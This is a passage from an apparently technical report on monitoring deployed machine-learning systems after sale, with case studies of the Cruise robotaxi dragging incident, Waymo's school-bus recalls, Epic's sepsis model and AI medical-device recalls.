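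The law still allows a machine to choose between modes that the designer has already assessed. For example, the designer can show before sale that the vehicle is safe at 1.5 metres per second with a scanner zone of 1.6 metres, and at 3 metres per second with a zone of 5.4 metres. The designer must also show that the zone always lengthens before the vehicle speeds up. The software can then switch between the two modes many times a day without a new approval. The certificates for tractors and balers work in a similar way. If the software calculated that a speed nobody had assessed, such as 4 metres per second, was acceptable under current conditions, the designer would have no approved basis for letting the vehicle drive that fast.

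## What reports from deployed systems have revealed

Monitoring a machine after sale reduces risk only if somebody notices that the original assessment was wrong. Official records show how this happened with two fleets of driverless taxis, and hospital researchers have documented a similar case with a medical alarm. The three cases show who had the relevant information and how long it took to reach the designer. They all became public because something went wrong, and accidents that a monitor prevents are seldom reported publicly, so they can't show how often runtime assessment succeeds.

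### The Cruise collision in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her, stopped for less than a tenth of a second, then set off again and dragged her about 6 metres. She survived with severe injuries.

According to its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), Cruise designed its cars to either pull over out of traffic or stay where they were after a collision, depending on what they had hit, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. Pulling over makes sense after a scraped door, but it is safe only if nobody is under the car.

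Cruise (2024) filed two investigation reports with a California regulator, one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and one by the engineering firm Exponent. The table is based on both reports and on the timeline in Koopman (2024), *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*. Times are in seconds from the taxi's impact.

| Time | Event | Taxi's software |
|---|---|---|
| −4.8 | The pedestrian is in the next lane and the other car is approaching her | Predicts paths that could cross, but doesn't consider a collision between the two |
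| −2.9 | The other car hits her at 35 km/h | Keeps the taxi at about 28 km/h |
| −0.8 | She enters the taxi's lane, 6.6 metres ahead | Doesn't brake |
| −0.25 | She is directly in front of the taxi | Detects an occupied space, brakes and steers right |
| 0 | The taxi hits her at 30 km/h | Classifies the collision as a side impact |
| 1.8 | The taxi stops and sets off again | Starts to pull over |
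| 5.8 | The taxi is dragging her | Detects a mismatch between the wheels and starts to stop |
| 8.8 | The taxi comes to rest | Ends the manoeuvre |

The software located an impact using the object's last tracked position. The pedestrian was so close that the laser sensors could detect only her raised leg, and the software wrongly placed her at the taxi's side. Its failure to recognise her as a pedestrian made no difference at this stage, because it treated every small object as a possible person. A map error also contributed. The taxi was already in the outermost lane, where it was supposed to stop, but the map mislabelled the lane's edge.

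Exponent concludes that the taxi may have been unable to avoid hitting her, but Koopman argues from Exponent's own braking analysis that immediate braking would have prevented the collision. The answer depends on the reaction time. A car travelling at 8.2 metres per second and 6.6 metres away from her would have to brake at about 7 metres per second squared if it reacted within 0.2 seconds, which is possible on a dry road. A delay of 0.5 seconds would raise the required braking to about 13 metres per second squared, more than a car can achieve on a dry road.

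A runtime monitor ended the dragging, although it was designed to detect faults in the car. One wheel had turned by a different amount from the others, so the software switched to a fallback and stopped the taxi. Otherwise, the taxi might have continued for up to 30 metres.

Some of the methods described earlier might have helped sooner. A Bayesian network like SINADRA's could have assigned a higher risk to a person standing in the next lane with a car approaching, and slowed the taxi before the first impact, since the software had already predicted both paths. An uncertainty wrapper could have assigned a high error probability to the side-impact result because the tracking had been intermittent. But the wrapper would have needed calibration cases with people lying close to the bumper, which are rare.

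*Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) suggests that after hitting something the size of a person, the car should wait for remote confirmation before it moves. This simpler rule would not have required a good estimate of the probability that somebody was under the car. If a designer considers dragging a person 10,000 times as bad as blocking a lane for a few minutes, pulling over is worthwhile only if that probability is below 1 in 10,000, and no car could justify such a low figure just after that kind of collision.

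### Six hours from the remote operators to the engineers

Remote staff in Arizona connected to the taxi within about five seconds. According to notes from a later internal interview, one of them saw that it "was already pulling over to the side". A contractor at the scene photographed a trail of blood. But Cruise's staff were not widely told that the taxi had moved with the pedestrian underneath until 3:45 the next morning, more than six hours after the crash, when an engineer worked it out from technical data.

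The full video was ready at 2:14 a.m., but the system did not notify staff until 6:28, after it had uploaded all the car's other data. Quinn Emanuel found no sign that Cruise spoke to the remote operators until its internal review more than a week later. The recorder had worked and witnesses had seen the dragging, but nobody had made sure that the recording and the witnesses' accounts reached the people assessing the risk.

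The authorities learned of the dragging even less directly. By the morning of 3 October, more than 100 employees knew about it, and notes from a preparatory meeting describe the taxi's movement as the "biggest issue candidly". In meetings with regulators that day, Cruise's staff played the video and waited for questions. Connection problems probably kept some officials from seeing the end of it. Quinn Emanuel found no proof that Cruise meant to mislead regulators, but called the approach fundamentally flawed. According to NHTSA, the US road safety agency, two of Cruise's written crash reports left out the dragging, and the agency discovered the omission through video it had requested. California suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October.

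On 3 October, Cruise's engineers asked whether to ground the fleet until they had a fix. The company's leaders decided that the data didn't justify doing so, and the chief executive reportedly called the accident an "edge case". Cruise didn't complete a risk estimate until 26 October. It estimated that a collision of this kind, with a risk of serious injury, would happen once every 16 million to 160 million kilometres, and it paused its driverless fleet the same day.

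The fleet had driven a little over 8 million kilometres. At the estimated rates, the chance of at least one such collision over that distance was between 5% and 39%, so the accident was not very surprising. The driving record alone could not have produced the estimate, because one event in 8 million kilometres only shows, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below about one in 1.7 million kilometres. Cruise therefore relied on simulation and a search of old driving data. It could have done much of that work before the crash if somebody had listed the hazard.

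Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles, and according to its recall report, the updated version would have kept the taxi still. In a settlement with NHTSA, Cruise agreed to pay $1.5 million and to report its software updates, its traffic violations and its mileage, which the standard crash reports lack. There is little evidence of how well the update worked on the road, since General Motors stopped funding the taxi service in December 2024.

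### Waymo's cars and stopped school buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025, Waymo's driverless taxis repeatedly stopped for such buses and then drove past them.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces this to two functions that had worked together until a software update made them unsafe in combination. One keeps the cars from holding up buses and other priority vehicles. The other predicts what other road users intend to do, and Waymo changed it in a release dated 20 August. After the change, the software sometimes classified a waiting car as blocking the school bus, and the car moved off.

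Waymo's monitoring found the first known case on 22 September. In October its engineers investigated a rise in the number of cars passing school buses and identified the cause. They installed a fix across the fleet between 5 and 17 November. This is the kind of feedback that Koopman and Kane's safety performance indicators are meant to provide, and it led to a fix without anyone being injured. The last update still came eight weeks after the first known case. At the two million miles a week given in NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the fleet drove about 16 million miles (26 million kilometres) in that time.

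People outside the company found the problem independently. NHTSA opened its investigation in October because of a media report about a car in Atlanta. The same incident prompted the school district in Austin, Texas, to review footage from its buses, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo to file voluntary software recall*. The buses carry cameras meant for fining human drivers who fail to stop, and the footage also provided field data on Waymo's learned driving system. Violation notices are mailed to the vehicle's registered owner, in this case Waymo.

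A formula based on time-to-collision would probably have missed the danger, because the way ahead was often clear. Waymo notes that its cars could still detect people and that no collisions occurred. But the law requires drivers to stop because a child may appear from behind the bus, so the risk exists before a child is visible. A detector of unfamiliar images wouldn't have helped either, since a school bus is a familiar sight. Running the August release on recorded encounters with school buses before installing it would have been the most promising method. That would have worked only if the software controlled when the car drove on during the replay and somebody checked for this mistake.

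### Whether the school bus update worked

On 20 November, Austin ISD wrote to Waymo that it had counted 19 violations since the start of the school year. The district's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025) adds that five of them came after Waymo said in a 5 November letter that updates were in place. The district concluded that the updates weren't working and asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road at school travel times.

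Those five cases don't prove that the fix failed, because Waymo was still installing it until 17 November. Without knowing each car's software version, nobody can tell whether the new release failed or the old one was still running. The total is more informative, because Waymo attributed only 12 citations to the fault it had found. At least seven of Austin's 19 violations are not among those 12, and they may have had other causes that the fix didn't address.

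Ekbatani (2026) reports in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* that the count of violations had reached 24 by mid-January 2026, five more than eight weeks earlier. If school holidays took up three of those weeks, the rate was one per school week, compared with about 1.4 before. At the old rate, five or fewer violations in five weeks would occur by chance about 30% of the time, so the figures don't show whether the update helped. They also don't include how many school buses the cars met.

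One of the later cases had a different cause, a remote assistant's mistaken answer. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by US accident investigators, describes a car that stopped correctly for a school bus in Austin on 12 January. Its software then sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant replied "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus.

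In this case, the automated part of the assessment had detected the uncertain situation and chosen the safe response, but the human assistant removed the precaution by mistake. Waymo could guard against this by having the car stay put while its own model detects flashing lights, whatever the assistant answers, or by asking a second assistant. Both would sometimes hold up traffic unnecessarily.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the recall had worked, because most of the incidents it had identified happened after the fix was complete. A longer period after the fix could contain most of the incidents even if the fix had reduced their rate. For example, 1.5 incidents a week for 13 weeks before the fix would total about 20, while half that rate over the 36 school weeks afterwards would total 27. A growing fleet and closer attention from schools would also raise the later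 count.

Waymo says it has had no citations since March, according to the blog post *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). If so, later changes may have solved the problem, but a count of citations misses incidents involving buses without cameras. To settle the question, NHTSA would need the number of encounters with stopped buses for each software version.

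### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment improves the chances of survival. Epic, an American supplier of hospital software, developed a model that calculates a patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Epic trained and tested the model on about 405,000 patient encounters from three health systems. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model despite little independent evidence of its accuracy.

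Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, tested it on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. Given one patient with sepsis and one without, the model gave the higher score to the right patient 63% of the time. Epic's own figure was 76% to 83%. At the alarm threshold in the study, these were the results:

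| | Stays with sepsis | Stays without sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 843 | 6,128 |
| No alarm | 1,709 | 29,775 |

Epic's sepsis model missed two thirds of sepsis cases, and only 12% of its alarms were correct. Doctors had already recognised sepsis in many of the patients it did find. The alarm identified only 183 patients who hadn't received antibiotics in time, or one for every 38 stays with an alarm. Epic replied that hospitals have to tune the model before use. Changing the alarm threshold would trade missed cases against false alarms, but it can't improve the model's area under the ROC curve of 63%, which measures how well the model separates patients with sepsis from those without it across all thresholds.

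The hospital could have found this out much sooner by assigning someone to count cases for a sequential test, which needed no new technology. Suppose it had required the alarm to catch at least half of all sepsis cases. If the alarm actually catches a third, the betting method described earlier needs about 60 cases to raise an alert, with its own false-alarm limit set at 2.5%. At about eight cases a day, the hospital would have had enough after roughly eight days, plus the time needed to confirm the diagnoses.

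*The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson et al., 2021) reports that the same hospital switched the alarms off in April 2020, after the arrival of COVID-19 patients had changed how the model behaved. Monitoring the alarm rate could have detected that change automatically, though it wouldn't have shown whether the extra alarms were justified.

In 2022, Epic revised the model and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients, according to the news outlet STAT. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) later found that the original version ranked patients correctly 87% of the time when predictions from the whole hospital stay were included. The figure fell to 62% for predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53% for those made before doctors had ordered a blood culture.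 Much of the model's apparent skill therefore came from information that existed because doctors already suspected sepsis. A runtime monitor that compares all scores with final diagnoses would report 87% and miss this fault, so its designer has to count only warnings that come early enough to be useful as successes.

### Thin public data on industrial robots

Factories and warehouses have no comparable public record. In November 2023, a robot that moved boxes of peppers at a sorting plant in South Korea crushed a technician who was checking its sensors. Press reports said the robot had apparently misidentified him as a box. If so, the accident involved the warehouse vehicle's central hazard, a sensor system that can't distinguish a person from its load. But the reports don't establish whether the robot used a learned model or what its sensors had measured.

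Official statistics are not much help in checking a risk estimate for an AI component. Layne (2023), in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, found 41 deaths by searching a national register for keywords. Most involved robots in a fixed position. Such a register records that a robot struck somebody, but checking an estimate requires more detailed records, which companies normally keep to themselves.

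### What recall figures add

The best aggregate data come from medical devices. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee et al., 2025) examined 950 devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. Sixty of them, or about 6%, had a total of 182 recalls, and about 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. The most common reason for recall was wrong measurements or diagnoses.

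All of these recalled products had passed their assessment before sale. But the figures don't separate faults in a learned model from faults in a device's ordinary software and hardware. The other 94% may also have faults, because a hospital that never compares a device's results with the final diagnoses can miss errors and so never report them.

Waymo's recalls suggest what kinds of problem appear in use. An early recall, described in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034*, concerned collisions with gates and chains. *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* (Miller, 2026) reports that in June 2026, after the recall over school buses, Waymo recalled almost 4,000 taxis because some had driven past ramp closures into construction sites. Two more recalls followed on 30 November. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports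 that cars had entered closed motorway lanes and failed to stay stopped when police officers signalled to them.

Any designer of a driverless car would know that it had to handle gates, roadworks, school buses and police officers, but would lack a reliable estimate of how often the software would get them wrong. Cruise's accident is closer to a case of an overlooked hazard, because the car was not designed to handle a person who was underneath it after the software had lost track of them.
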